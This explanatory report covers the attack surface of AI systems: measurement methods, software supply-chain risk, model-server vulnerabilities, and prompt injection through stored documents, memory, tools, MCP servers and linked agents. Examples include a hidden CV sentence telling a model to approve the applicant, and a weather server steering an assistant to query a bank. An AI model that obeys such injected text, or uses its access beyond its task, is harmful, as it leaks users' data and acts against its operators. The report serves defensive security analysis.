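# How growing complexity, fast code change and staff turnover widen the attack surface of AI systems

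## What an attack surface is and how it is measured

An attack surface is the set of parts of a system that an attacker can use to put data in, take data out or gain control. Engineers use the concept to compare versions of a program and to decide which parts to remove or lock. Like other software, AI systems have network connections, files and user accounts. They also have trained models, text stores that the models read, and tools that the models operate. Developers add these parts quickly and often rewrite the code around them, while engineers join and leave their teams. Any of these changes could give an attacker a new way in or keep an old one open longer.

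Consider a support assistant on the website of a company that makes household appliances. It has four parts. A language model sits in one large file of weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. A serving program receives questions, runs the model and returns the answers. A document store holds manuals and repair notes. One tool lets the model look up a customer's order. Anyone can ask a question, and customers who sign in can also add repair notes or ask about their orders. An administrator loads new weights when the company updates the model. An attacker could touch this service in several places:

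- the question box and the sign-in form, which accept text from anyone on the internet;
- the answers, which could carry out data that the person asking should not see;
- the document store, because the serving program copies passages from customers' notes into the model's input;
- the order tool, which sends requests to a database and brings text back;
- the weights file, which an intruder could copy or replace;
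- the administrator's connection, which gives control over all the rest.

The example leaves aside the large stack of outside software on which a real service rests.

### Surface, flaws, complexity and time

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines an *attack surface* as the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or extract data. Everyday usage is looser, and *Attack Surface Definitions*, a literature review by Theisen, Munaiah and colleagues, found that professionals mean different things by the phrase. A poster of the same title by Theisen, Munaiah and Williams reported that 71% of papers neither defined it nor cited a definition.

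People often confuse the attack surface with vulnerabilities, complexity and exposure windows. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit. Complexity is the number of parts in a system and connections between them, and it makes the effects of a change harder to foresee. An exposure window is the time during which an attacker can use a vulnerability or stolen credential, from when it appears until it is removed. All four often grow together, but not necessarily.

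If the appliance maker changes one setting so that visitors can add repair notes without signing in, the attack surface grows, but the code has the same flaws and the same parts as before. If an engineer rewrites the code that reads the notes and forgets to check their length, the service gains a vulnerability at an entry point that already existed. Howard, Pincus and Wing's *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces* illustrates a vulnerability with a similar mistake, in which a program that should reject any input longer than 512 characters instead runs instructions hidden in the input. If the team splits the code that shares out work among processors into a dozen modules, only complexity grows, because no outside text passes through that code. The exposure window can grow with no change to the software. If a supplier publishes a fix on Monday, a team that installs it on Friday stays exposed three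 days longer than a team that installs it on Tuesday.

Two cases illustrate the difference between a flaw in software and the software's attack surface. *Measuring the Attack Surfaces of SAP Business Applications* (Manadhata, Karabulut and Wing, 2008) reports that Firefox 1.5 and 2.0 contained the same flaw in their code for an old encryption protocol, but attackers could not exploit it in version 2.0 because its developers had reduced the attack surface. The Sasser worm spread through a flaw in a Windows interface for remote requests. Everyone could reach that interface in Windows 2000 and Windows XP, but Microsoft had restricted it to local administrators in Windows Server 2003, which the worm did not affect. The Sasser case is only anecdotal evidence, and Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007) present it as such in *An Approach to Measuring A System’s Attack Surface*.

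### From counting features to weighing entry points

Michael Howard of Microsoft introduced the idea of an attack surface informally for Windows. He, Pincus and Wing then built a score from 20 features that offer likely opportunities for attack. Each instance of a feature adds a weight to the score. An open network socket adds 1.0. A background service adds 0.4, plus 0.8 if it starts by default and 0.9 if it runs with administrator rights. A user account adds 0.7, or 1.6 if it belongs to an administrator. Windows NT 4.0 with its web server scored 598.3 in its default configuration and 395.4 after the researchers followed a security checklist.

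Howard and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the total. It adds together different units, such as sockets and accounts, so a system with many sockets and no accounts can get the same total as one with many accounts and no sockets. They advise comparing the features class by class, and only between versions of the same system.

A harder problem was that the list and the weights came from expert knowledge of Windows. Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *A Formal Model for a System’s Attack Surface*, recount how they tried the method on four versions of Linux, found no systematic way to set the weights, and fell back on plain counts. Their own method begins with the movement of data instead of a list of past attacks. It covers three kinds of resource:

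- **Methods** are named pieces of code that take input and return results. A method is an entry point if it receives data from outside the system and an exit point if it sends data out. It can do so directly, or indirectly through another method that passes the data along.
- **Channels** are the connections through which an outsider reaches the methods, such as a network socket.
- **Untrusted data items** are stored files or records that the system reads or writes and that an attacker might also reach.

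Resources differ in how useful they are to an attacker, so each one gets a ratio, its damage potential divided by the attacker's effort. For a method, damage potential depends on the privilege with which the code runs, because an attacker who takes over a method gains its privilege. Effort depends on the access rights that the attacker must first obtain. The analyst ranks the levels of privilege and access and gives each a number. The result is three sums, which stay separate:

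⟨ Σ ratio(methods), Σ ratio(channels), Σ ratio(data items) ⟩

For the support assistant, one can use the numbers Manadhata and colleagues chose for two mail servers. Code that runs as root, with full control of the machine, has a damage potential of 5, and code that runs under a special service account has 4. Effort is 1 for a method open to anyone, 3 for one that needs a customer's sign-in, and 4 for one that needs an administrator's sign-in.

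| Entry or exit point | Damage potential | Effort | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a sign-in | 4 | 1 | 4.00 |
| Receive a question | 4 | 1 | 4.00 |
| Read passages from the document store | 4 | 1 | 4.00 |
| Return an answer | 4 | 1 | 4.00 |
| Add a repair note | 4 | 3 | 1.33 |
| Send a request to the order tool | 4 | 3 | 1.33 |
| Receive the tool's result | 4 | 3 | 1.33 |
| Load new weights | 5 | 4 | 1.25 |

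The methods total 21.25 before rounding. The public web connection counts 1. The administrator's connection and the link to the order database each count 0.25, since both require an account on the company's own machines, so the channels total 1.50. For the data items, we need only consider who can write to them. The weights file counts 1/5 because only root can change it, and the document store counts 1/3 because any signed-in customer can change it. The data items total 0.53, and the whole measurement is ⟨21.25, 1.50, 0.53⟩.

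These figures are mainly useful for comparing one version of the system with another. If the company requires a sign-in before anyone can ask a question, three of the ratios drop from 4.00 to 1.33 and the first sum falls to 13.25. If it instead keeps the question box open and adds a second tool that any visitor can trigger, the tool adds one exit point and one entry point at 4.00 each, and the first sum rises to 29.25.

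### Two file servers compared

Manadhata and colleagues applied the method to two programs that transfer files over a network, ProFTPD and Wu-FTPD. The programs are about the same size. ProFTPD has 28,000 lines of code and 107 direct entry and exit points, and Wu-FTPD has 26,000 lines and 109 points. For methods, channels and data, ProFTPD measured ⟨312.99, 1.00, 18.90⟩ and Wu-FTPD ⟨392.33, 1.00, 17.60⟩. (The published counts and weights add up to 322.0 for ProFTPD's methods, not 312.99, but ProFTPD still scores lower.) Most of the gap in methods comes from code that runs as root and that anyone can reach before signing in. Wu-FTPD has 39 such points and ProFTPD has 27. ProFTPD is therefore the safer choice on methods, while Wu-FTPD is slightly better on data. The result fits the programs' history, since developers who had worked on Wu-FTPD wrote ProFTPD from scratch to be more secure.

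However, the ranking depends on the weights. When the researchers widened the steps between privilege levels to 17 and set the steps between access levels at 6, the order reversed, with ProFTPD scoring 1,785.3 and Wu-FTPD 1,672.1. They recommend medium steps for privilege and medium or large steps for access. The choice of weights hardly mattered for the two mail servers, because one had far more entry and exit points. A small difference in score may therefore reflect only the analyst's choice of weights, though a large one is fairly safe to act on.

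The same researchers tested the reasoning behind the measure in two ways. They surveyed 20 experienced Linux administrators, and 70% accepted the ratio as a sign of how likely attackers are to use a resource. They also found, in 202 observations from 110 Microsoft security bulletins, that severity ratings rose with the privilege of the flawed method and fell as the access it required became harder to get. Neither test compared a program's score with the attacks on that program. Manadhata and Wing later reported that most of the security patches they examined in open-source software lowered the measurement. This supports a link between attack surface and risk, but it can't be used to convert a difference in score into a number of break-ins.

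### What the score leaves out

Manadhata and Wing compare their sums to a standard risk calculation, which multiplies the consequence of each event by its probability. Since nobody can reliably predict which methods contain flaws, they set every probability to 1, as if every method had an exploitable vulnerability. The score is therefore the same whether the code was written carefully or carelessly. Manadhata, Kaynar and Wing (2007), in *A Formal Model for A System's Attack Surface*, describe it as a measure of "exposure" to attacks, not of code quality. Because the ratios are simply added, a system with 1,000 entry points of ratio 1 scores higher than a system with a single entry point of ratio 999, although most people would think the single point more dangerous. Manadhata and Wing do not expect such extremes between similar systems, but an AI service that gains one very powerful tool may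 be an exception.

In the table above, loading new weights counts 1.25 whether the company has two administrators or twenty. An attacker needs only one administrator's password, and with twenty people there are more chances to steal one. The older Windows score did count accounts. At 1.6 each, eighteen more administrators would have added 28.8. The later formal method has a systematic basis but leaves out accounts, so its score does not change when staff join, change teams or leave with their accounts still active.

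**Change over time.** Each measurement describes one configuration. Howard and colleagues note that a system that ships with its features off can become as exposed as any other once its owner turns them on. Repeated measurements help track such changes. Manadhata and colleagues measured three successive releases of one component of SAP's business software. The number of entry and exit points rose from 63 to 67 to 75, and the attack surface score rose from 4,649 to 4,687 to 5,298.44. The third release added twice as many points as the second but about sixteen times as much to the score, so a plain count would have missed most of the increase. The score would have risen further if the developers had not closed one public interface to outside callers.

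Manadhata and Wing also prove that a release which only adds resources to the previous one has more potential attacks. The result is weaker than it sounds, because their model counts any run in which data crosses the system's boundary as a "potential attack", including ordinary use. Measurements taken at each release also don't show how many edits engineers made in between or how long a flaw stayed open, so vulnerability lifetimes need separate data.

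The model also excludes side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from signs such as timing, and it makes no assumptions about the attacker's skill or resources.

### What AI developers protect, and from whom

In these measurements, damage potential means technical control over a machine and excludes the value of what the machine holds. The weights file contributes 0.20 to the support assistant's score, the smallest entry in the calculation, even though it may be the most expensive thing the company owns.

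Anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying to train it. Credentials (passwords, keys, tokens and certificates) can turn a small intrusion into a large one, because a single key may open the weights, the code and the customer database. User data includes the questions people type and the documents they upload, which can be more revealing than an ordinary customer record. Developers also have to protect the training and release process. An attacker who can alter the training data, the code or the build pipeline (the automated system that tests, packages and releases software) can change what every user later receives, perhaps without touching the running service.

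Criminals look for data to sell or systems to hold to ransom. Competitors and foreign intelligence services have more use for model weights and training methods, and an intelligence service can spend years on one target. Employees, contractors and former staff whose accounts still work already have access that outsiders have to steal. Some attackers break into a supplier and reach the developer through the supplier's software. An AI agent that uses its access for something outside its task can do the same kinds of damage, even if no person intended it.

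## How software dependencies add points of entry

Most of the code in the support assistant's serving program comes from outside the company. Its engineers wrote the part that receives a question and returns an answer, and they installed packages to run the model, split text into pieces and read images. Such packages are called dependencies. A dependency is direct if the team chose it and transitive if another dependency brought it in. If a dependency has a flaw that outside input can reach, an attacker can exploit it. An attacker who gains control of a dependency's next release can also add malicious code and wait for teams to update. The attack surface scores described above measure a running program, so they don't cover the suppliers who can change it.

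### What one installation brings in

Suppose the engineers install transformers, a Python package from the company Hugging Face that defines and runs language models. One command starts the following steps:

1. The installer, pip, looks up the name on PyPI, the public registry where Python developers publish packages.
2. It reads the list of packages that transformers requires. PyPI Stats' *transformers* page shows nine for version 5.4.0, including numpy for arithmetic, tokenizers for splitting text and huggingface-hub for downloading models.
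3. It reads the lists that belong to those nine packages, then the lists of any packages named there, until no new names appear.
4. It chooses a version of each package that satisfies all the lists and installs the whole set. Unless the team has pinned its versions, pip usually takes the newest one that fits.

Some packages arrive as source code, and pip runs their build scripts during installation. Most package code runs later, when a program imports the package. Importing runs the package's start-up file, which often imports further packages. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2025), in *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks*, point out that Python does not isolate the packages in a program from each other. Any package that the program imports, even indirectly, can read and change the program's variables. As a harmless demonstration, Gao and colleagues wrote a package whose start-up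 file changed the value of pi in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, to 3.0. Any program that imported their package then got 3.0 from PyTorch, whatever the order of the imports. A malicious package could weaken a model's defences in the same way, without the odd network traffic that security tools look for.

A team that runs the command therefore trusts the maintainers of every package in the set, the build pipelines that publish those packages, and PyPI itself. It also relies on each maintainer to keep their password or token safe. According to *Stdlib or Third-Party?* (2026), PyPI holds nearly 900,000 projects, and language models often invent package names when writing code. An attacker could register one of those names and supply the missing package.

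Gao and colleagues count 305 direct and transitive dependencies for transformers and 14 for requests, a popular package for fetching web pages. They conclude that transformers has 20 times as many potential entry points for supply-chain attacks, which reach their target through a supplier. The figure of 305 looks high for a package with nine requirements. PyPI Stats lists another 72 optional packages, nine of which belong to the testing tool pytest, and Gao and colleagues describe the requests figure as the total "even at the development time". Their 305 therefore probably includes packages that only the developers of transformers, or users of special features, would install. (This is a rough check, because version 5.4.0 came out after their count.)

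A team that installs only what transformers requires gets more than nine packages, but probably far fewer than 305. PyTorch is on the optional list, but the support assistant needs it or a similar library to run a model. The testing packages aren't installed on the appliance maker's server, but they run on the computers of the developers who write the next release of transformers.

The general pattern is more reliable than the factor of 20. Gao and colleagues also counted dependencies for PyPI packages from the 50 most popular machine-learning projects and the 50 most popular Linux projects on GitHub. The machine-learning packages had many more dependencies, and no package from the Linux projects had more than 150.

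### The size of a whole stack

A company that trains and serves models also needs databases, schedulers, monitoring tools and other software. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) measured a reference stack of 48 open-source projects that together cover the path from collecting data to answering users. They listed the roles such a stack must fill, such as a training scheduler, a model registry and a database for finding similar passages of text, and a language model proposed projects for each role, with references. They kept a project only if a primary source, such as an AI laboratory's engineering blog, documented its use in production. They fixed each project at one released version, traced its dependencies with its programming language's package manager, and counted lines of code, excluding comments, blank lines and generated files.

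The 48 projects contain 82.6 million lines of code and list 4,664 packages as direct dependencies. Following the dependencies of those packages through every level gives 11,508 packages and another 309 million lines. On average, dependencies thus add almost four lines that nobody on the team selected for each line in a chosen project.

Shared infrastructure makes up 51 million of the 82.6 million lines, or about 62%, and brings in most of the transitive packages. It includes the software that packages programs into containers and places them on machines, the systems that build and release code, and the tools that collect logs. Data collection, training and serving all use these same components. The components are general-purpose and must work with many kinds of machines, networks and storage, which probably explains much of their size.

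Cesarano and Monperrus argue that a compromise of one shared infrastructure component can reach every stage, because shared infrastructure accounts for so much of the stack's code. The line count doesn't establish this, since a program's size doesn't determine how many stages it serves. Their examples of sharing are better evidence. When NVIDIA updates a base image, a ready-made environment on which other containers are built, the update changes both the training jobs and the running services that use the image. A single build pipeline may publish packages, export models and update the live service, and it holds the credentials for each task. An intruder who controls the pipeline can add malicious code to a release that still carries a valid signature, as happened in the 2026 compromise of LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to language models.

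The totals depend on which projects the researchers chose. They call the stack representative, but a model asked for suggestions may favour famous projects. Few companies would run all 48. The appliance maker, which only serves one model, would need a small part of the stack, so the totals overstate its exposure. The totals are too low for a company that runs everything, because the researchers did not trace transitive dependencies for components written in C and C++ and left out software that programs need only while running, such as graphics drivers.

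They also did not measure an ordinary online service for comparison. Much of the shared infrastructure, including the container manager Kubernetes and the monitoring system Prometheus, would support any large website. The measurement therefore shows the size of an AI stack but not how much of it is there because of AI.

### From a count to a probability

A simple model shows how the number of packages might affect risk. Suppose each of *n* packages has the same chance *p* of being compromised in a year, and that the compromises are independent. The chance that all of them stay safe is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one compromise is:

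1 − (1 − p)^n

The table applies this to the three counts above. The values of *p* are assumptions chosen for illustration, and no measurement supports them.

| Assumed yearly chance per package | 14 packages | 305 packages | 11,508 packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0014% | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.014% | 0.3% | 11% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.14% | 3.0% | 68% |

When the result is small, it is close to *n* times *p*, so doubling the number of packages roughly doubles the risk. As the result approaches 100%, each further package adds less. Under this formula, risk never grows faster than the number of packages. If dependencies compound with other problems, something must be raising *p*, such as worse maintenance, or making each compromise more damaging.

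The assumption of independence is wrong, because one person often maintains several packages. If the 11,508 packages fell into groups of ten, each with one maintainer whose stolen password would compromise all ten, there would be only about 1,151 separate chances of a compromise. With each package's chance still at 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one compromise in a year would fall from the formula's 11% to 1.1%. Each compromise would produce ten malicious packages, so the expected number per year would stay at 0.115.

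Attackers also prefer some packages to others. Wired-Gov's *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem* (2026) describes the Shai-Hulud attack of 2025, in which attackers compromised a handful of widely used packages and reached thousands of other projects through routine updates. AI projects share a fairly small set of such packages. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) examined 52 open-source language-model projects and found that only 11% of their packages, mostly well-known ones, appeared more than ten times. The rest were mostly non-standard and, according to the study, unevenly maintained. Popular packages are more valuable targets, but obscure ones may go unmonitored, so a single value of *p* fits neither group well.

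A compromised package does not always lead to a break-in, because a team that installs no update while the malicious release is available never receives it.

### Flaws in the software that serves models

Attackers can exploit a flaw they can reach in the software without compromising its supplier. Model servers are particularly exposed because they are built to accept requests over a network. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a new class of network software that developed in about two years, including model servers such as Ollama and vLLM, platforms for building agents, and tools that manage experiments and models. Individuals and small teams with little security experience often run these programs and connect them directly to untrusted networks.

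AI components change quickly, and many number their releases in unusual ways. A security scanner normally checks whether an installed version falls within a vulnerable range, such as "before 0.14.1". That check doesn't work when a project labels a build "b7824" or "latest". Yang and colleagues built a scanner to handle this problem. It has more than 1,400 vulnerability rules for over 75 AI components. They have an interest in stressing the weakness of older scanners, but anyone can easily confirm the numbering problem by looking at the version labels.

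vLLM had a serious flaw of this kind. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database from February 2026, covers versions from 0.8.3 until the fix in 0.14.1. The attack combined two mistakes. When someone sent an invalid image, vLLM returned an error message that revealed a memory address. Computers normally place programs at random positions in memory so that attackers cannot aim at them, and the leaked address cut the possible positions from about four billion to about eight. The attacker could then use a flaw in a decoder for JPEG 2000, an image format, to run commands on the server.

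The decoder belongs to OpenCV and FFmpeg, two general-purpose libraries for images and video. A team that chose vLLM to answer questions also took on code for an image format its customers might never use. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) notes that vLLM does not require a sign-in by default, and that the attack was possible even with an access key turned on. On the scale used for the support assistant, this entry point has an effort of 1, the lowest value. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* page rates the flaw critical because an attacker can take full control without an account or any action by a user.

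MITRE's *CVE-2026-22807* record describes another flaw in vLLM. Versions from 0.10.1 until the fix in 0.14.0 could run Python code stored alongside a model as soon as the server started. A vLLM setting is supposed to block such code unless the operator allows it, but one part of the program did not check the setting. An attacker who could influence which model the server loaded, or change the files in the model's folder, could run code on the machine without sending a request. Even a working check would not have protected everyone, since Gao and colleagues report that developers often write the permission into their programs.

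A security fix can miss a second copy of the same mistake. After three advisories about unsafe web addresses and file paths, vLLM's developers added checks to the component that fetches images and audio. A later entry in GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package* describes code for one model family that fetched these files itself, without the checks. Each kind of model that a server supports may need its own input code, and the developers have to protect every version of it.

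### Flaws copied between projects

Developers also copy code from one project to another, and any flaws come with it. In 2024 the security company Oligo Security found that Llama Stack, Meta's software for building applications on its Llama models, received data over a network in pickle, Python's format for saving objects. Loading pickled data can run code inside it, so a program should never load it from an untrusted source. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* reports the same unsafe pattern in model-serving software from NVIDIA and Microsoft and in the open-source projects vLLM and SGLang. Developers had copied files between projects, sometimes line for line.

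Oligo Security sells security products and gave the pattern its catchy name, but the developers' response supports its account of the danger. DigiconAsia lists separate vulnerability records for several of the projects. NVIDIA fixed its TensorRT-LLM software in version 0.18.2, Modular fixed its Max Server, and Meta replaced the unsafe format with a safer one. vLLM's older engine remained vulnerable at the time of the report. The severity of Meta's original flaw is less clear, because The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) gives it two scores on a ten-point scale, 6.3 and 9.3.

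Dependency counts leave out copied code, so a project with few dependencies can still contain a great deal of code from other projects. If vLLM had imported the faulty code as a package, its dependency list would have named the package, and a fix could have arrived as an update. When a developer pastes code into a project instead, the dependency list doesn't show where it came from. Meta's fix did not change the copies, so each project had to find and fix its own.

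### Dependency code that never runs

Counting packages may exaggerate the danger, because a program often uses only a small part of each one. *Stdlib or Third-Party?* mentions vulnerabilities in code that an application never runs as one of the drawbacks of Python's package system. An attacker may have no way to exploit such vulnerabilities. For example, the attack that GitLab describes for the vLLM image flaw needs a server that runs a video model. If the support assistant runs a text-only model, the faulty decoder may be on its disk, but that attack cannot reach it.

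*Characterizing Deep Learning Package Supply Chains in PyPI* (2023) tested whether packages use the dependencies they install. It took random samples of packages that depend, directly or through other packages, on TensorFlow or PyTorch, the two best-known machine-learning frameworks. Of the packages that could be checked, 305 of 327 in the TensorFlow group (93.3%) and 334 of 338 in the PyTorch group (98.8%) imported the dependencies they installed.

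These percentages rule out that most such dependencies are completely unused, but they don't settle the objection. The researchers checked only dependencies within the TensorFlow or PyTorch group, and a package built on PyTorch is very likely to import PyTorch. A small helper package outside the group might go unused more often. The study also counts a package as used whether a program uses one of its functions or all of them, so it doesn't measure what share of the 309 million lines ever runs.

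For accidental flaws, the objection is largely right. A team learns more by asking whether outside data can reach the faulty code than by counting packages. But the answer can change even if no one installs anything new. If the appliance maker switches to a model that accepts video, so that customers can show a leaking dishwasher, the old decoder becomes part of the attack surface, and someone has to remember that it is there.

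The objection is much weaker for malicious releases. An attacker who controls a package can put harmful code in its start-up file, which runs on import even if the program never calls the package's functions. In the demonstration by Gao and colleagues, importing the package was enough to change PyTorch's value for pi. The team therefore has to trust every imported package fully, however little of its code the program uses.

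Even so, many of the 11,508 packages in the 48-project stack belong to separate programs with their own memory, such as schedulers and monitoring tools. A malicious package in a monitoring tool can't directly rewrite variables in the model server. To get beyond the monitoring tool, it would need that tool's credentials or another flaw.

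## How connections between models, data and tools add points of entry

A language model may act on text from any part of an AI service, so programs with separate memory can still affect each other through the text they exchange. An outsider who can write to one part may therefore be able to influence what the model does with the others.

### Why text can act as an instruction

When a customer asks the support assistant a question, the serving program combines the company's instructions, the question and any passages from the document store into a single text called a prompt. The model reads all of it and predicts the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In a prompt injection attack, someone gets text into the prompt that the model follows as if the company had written it. The attacker can type the text as a question or leave it in a document that the model will read later.

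In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a blog post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C (2025) compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a website form. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it processes both instructions and data as tokens to continue. His example is a recruiter's system that uses a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may do so.

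Developers can mark which text is data, or train models to give the company's instructions priority. Both lower the chance of a successful attack, but David C thinks that probably no method will ever rule out prompt injection completely. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that it has authority the attacker lacks and that an attacker can always hope to misdirect it. He advises designers to plan for the worst case, in which injected text can do whatever an attacker with direct access to the model's tools could do. Many injected instructions fail, so this is an upper limit, but a designer can't know in advance which wording will work.

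### Adding parts to the support assistant

If the support assistant started with no document store or order tool, the visitor's question would be the only outside text, and only that visitor would see the answer. A visitor who tricked the model would mostly get a strange answer to their own question. Each part the company adds brings new input and new authority. It also moves text across a trust boundary, a line between parts of a system that different people control or that deserve different degrees of trust.

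The company first adds the document store, which brings a new input, the repair notes that any signed-in customer can write, and a new authority, permission to read the store. Text from one customer's account can now enter another customer's conversation. An injected note could make the model give the owner of a leaking dishwasher dangerous advice or a fraudster's phone number. If the website treats answers as web-page code instead of plain text, the note could also carry a script that runs in the owner's browser, a long-known flaw called cross-site scripting. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) describes how models can carry such flaws from one part of a web application to another.

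The order tool lets the model request details from a database that visitors can't reach, so text now crosses from the public website into the company's internal systems. The model also takes in whatever the database returns, including delivery instructions that customers typed. How much authority the model gains depends on the account the tool uses. A successful injection exposes one customer's details if that account can read only the signed-in customer's orders, but an attacker could ask for a stranger's address if it can read every order.

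The company then gives the assistant long-term memory, so that returning customers don't have to describe their dishwasher again. After each conversation the model writes a summary, which it reads when the customer comes back. The model can now write to storage, and its own summaries become a new input that crosses the boundary between one conversation and the next. If an injected instruction gets from a repair note into a summary, the exposure window stays open until someone both deletes the note and clears the memory.

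Finally, the company connects a second agent, run by a repair contractor. An agent is a program in which a model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, and this one books visits and orders spare parts. The first model can now cause someone to spend money, and it receives the agent's replies as new input. The contractor's agent never reads the repair notes, but it reads requests that the first model wrote after reading them, and it may treat those requests as trusted because they come from a business partner.

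Neumann and Singh (2026) use "cascade" in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* for effects that build up as components run by different parties act on each other's output. Each party usually sees only its own components. For example, an appliance maker could test its assistant and a contractor could test its agent, but neither would find out whether a repair note can lead to a booking when the two systems are connected.

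### Counting routes as well as parts

A system of n parts has n(n − 1)/2 possible direct connections, one for each pair of parts. Each part can pair with n − 1 others, and the product n(n − 1) counts every pair twice. Going from four parts to eight raises the number of possible connections from 6 to 28. Real designs use far fewer. If every other part connects only to the model, there are n − 1 connections.

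A model can relay text between parts of a system that have no direct connection. *Trivial Trojans* (2025) demonstrates this with a weather service and a bank that a user has connected to the same AI assistant. Each service connects through a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024 for linking models to outside tools. The weather server can't query the banking server, but it can instruct the assistant to do so. Anthropic's Claude Desktop application asks the user before each tool call, though the protocol only recommends this check.

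It is therefore more useful to count the routes from each source of text the model reads to each effect it can cause. A model with s sources and t effects has s × t routes. For the support assistant, the sources are the question, the documents, the order details, the memory and the second agent's replies. The effects are the answer, an order lookup, a change to the memory and a request to the second agent.

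| Support assistant | Parts | Pairs | Sources | Effects | Routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website and model | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Document store added | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Order tool added | 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Memory added | 5 | 10 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Second agent added | 6 | 15 | 5 | 4 | 20 |

The number of parts triples from the first row to the last, while the number of routes rises from 1 to 20. Manadhata and Wing's attack surface score would not capture most of this growth, because it adds a fixed amount for a new tool, regardless of how many sources can influence it.

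Many of the 20 routes are harmless. For example, a customer's question is supposed to trigger a lookup of that customer's order. A route becomes dangerous when it lets the author of a text trigger an action they aren't allowed to take themselves. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) similarly models threats as untrusted content that reaches a high-privilege tool. The number of dangerous routes depends on who can write to each source, what each tool can do, and whether text from the source can reach a model that controls the tool.

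David C recommends a rule from an online discussion: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Applied strictly, the rule would take the order tool away from the support assistant whenever it reads another customer's repair note. That would make the assistant safer but less useful, since customers may want help with a repair and an order in one conversation. The company could instead isolate the two tasks in separate models. A single model with four sources and four effects has 16 routes from source to effect, while two models with two of each have 8 in total. This reduction disappears if the models pass text to each other freely.

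*Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) examined 1,360 MCP servers and found that 370 (27.2%) had at least one tool that could serve as a step in an attack that leaks private data. A working attack would need a suitable combination of these tools. Because most of the servers offered only one kind of capability, a team that inspects each server separately could miss a dangerous combination.

### Couplings that no file declares

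Besides the declared dependencies that an installer can check, AI systems contain couplings that no list records, as Cesarano and Monperrus point out:

- An adapter is a small file of extra weights that adjusts a large model to a task. It works only with the exact base model for which someone trained it, and its behaviour with any other version is unpredictable.
- A search index for documents depends on an embedding model, which turns each passage into a list of numbers so that similar passages get similar numbers. If a team changes the embedding model without rebuilding the index, the search compares numbers that no longer correspond.
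- A prompt that asks for answers in a certain format depends on how the model follows that request. A new model may arrange its answers differently, and the program that reads them may misinterpret them.

In all three cases the service may keep returning plausible answers without an error message.

A safeguard can depend on another part in the same way. Suppose the appliance maker's model returns order details in labelled fields, and a filter blanks out the field labelled "address" before the answer leaves the company. If the company then installs a new model that puts the address in a field labelled "delivery", the filter will still pass its old tests but no longer hide the address. Because the filter itself hasn't changed, nobody has a reason to review it. An alarm that detects attackers by counting the model's refusals could also fail if the new model words its refusals differently.

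Failures can be hard to trace when several connected parts of a system change at around the same time. Cesarano and Monperrus describe a service whose answers get worse after a team rebuilds the index, tightens a filter and edits the prompt within two weeks. Without a record of which versions produced each answer, the team can't tell which change was responsible, and may notice the problem only after complaints accumulate. A team may take even longer to notice a disabled safeguard, because attackers who benefit from it won't report it.

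A company that rents its model has even less control, because the provider can replace the model without notice. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a test in which GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers dropped from 84% to 51% within three months. Users could not go back to the earlier version. The test didn't involve a safeguard, but it shows that a rented model's behaviour can change a great deal.

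The idea goes back to *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 Google paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues. It borrowed the term "technical debt", which Ward Cunningham introduced in 1992 for the extra work that moving quickly in software development creates later. The paper calls the debt hidden because it lies in the connections between parts and doesn't show up in the code of any one of them. Its best-known principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything", is that a change to one input can alter how a model uses all the others, because the model mixes its inputs. Even correcting a badly calibrated input can make predictions worse if the model has learned to compensate for the error. The paper also describes "undeclared consumers", systems that use a model's output without its owners' knowledge.

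The paper draws on experience at Google and is mainly about maintenance costs. The slogan overstates the problem, since many changes have no noticeable effect. But a team can't easily tell in advance which changes are safe, and if one of the undeclared consumers is a security filter, a wrong guess may cause a data leak.

Sculley and colleagues estimate that a mature system might contain at most 5% machine-learning code and at least 95% "glue code", which moves data into and out of general-purpose packages. RAND's *How AI Architecture Shapes Security Risk* says most real-world failures of high-risk AI systems occur in glue code and the software that coordinates models and tools, but it gives no counts to support this.

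### What security advisories record

In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) studied GitHub security advisories, notices that describe a flaw in a software package and list the affected versions. They searched advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 for keywords such as the names of models and agent frameworks, and found 295 advisories on 133 packages. After reading the packages' documentation, they excluded 33 packages that had little to do with language models. That left 260 advisories, from which they drew a random sample of 100.

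Two researchers independently labelled each advisory in the sample using a list of ten risks for language-model applications from OWASP, an organisation that publishes security guidance. An advisory could receive several labels. Before discussion, the researchers' agreement was 0.76 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The coding mistakes themselves were familiar. The most common in the full set of 295 were code injection (24 advisories), command injection (22) and unsafe loading of saved data (22), the mistake that spread from Llama Stack to other projects. The researchers found no new class of coding mistake specific to language models. The OWASP labels describe how an attacker could reach and use a flaw:

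| OWASP label | Meaning | Advisories out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | Risk from outside models, data, tools or packages | 44 |
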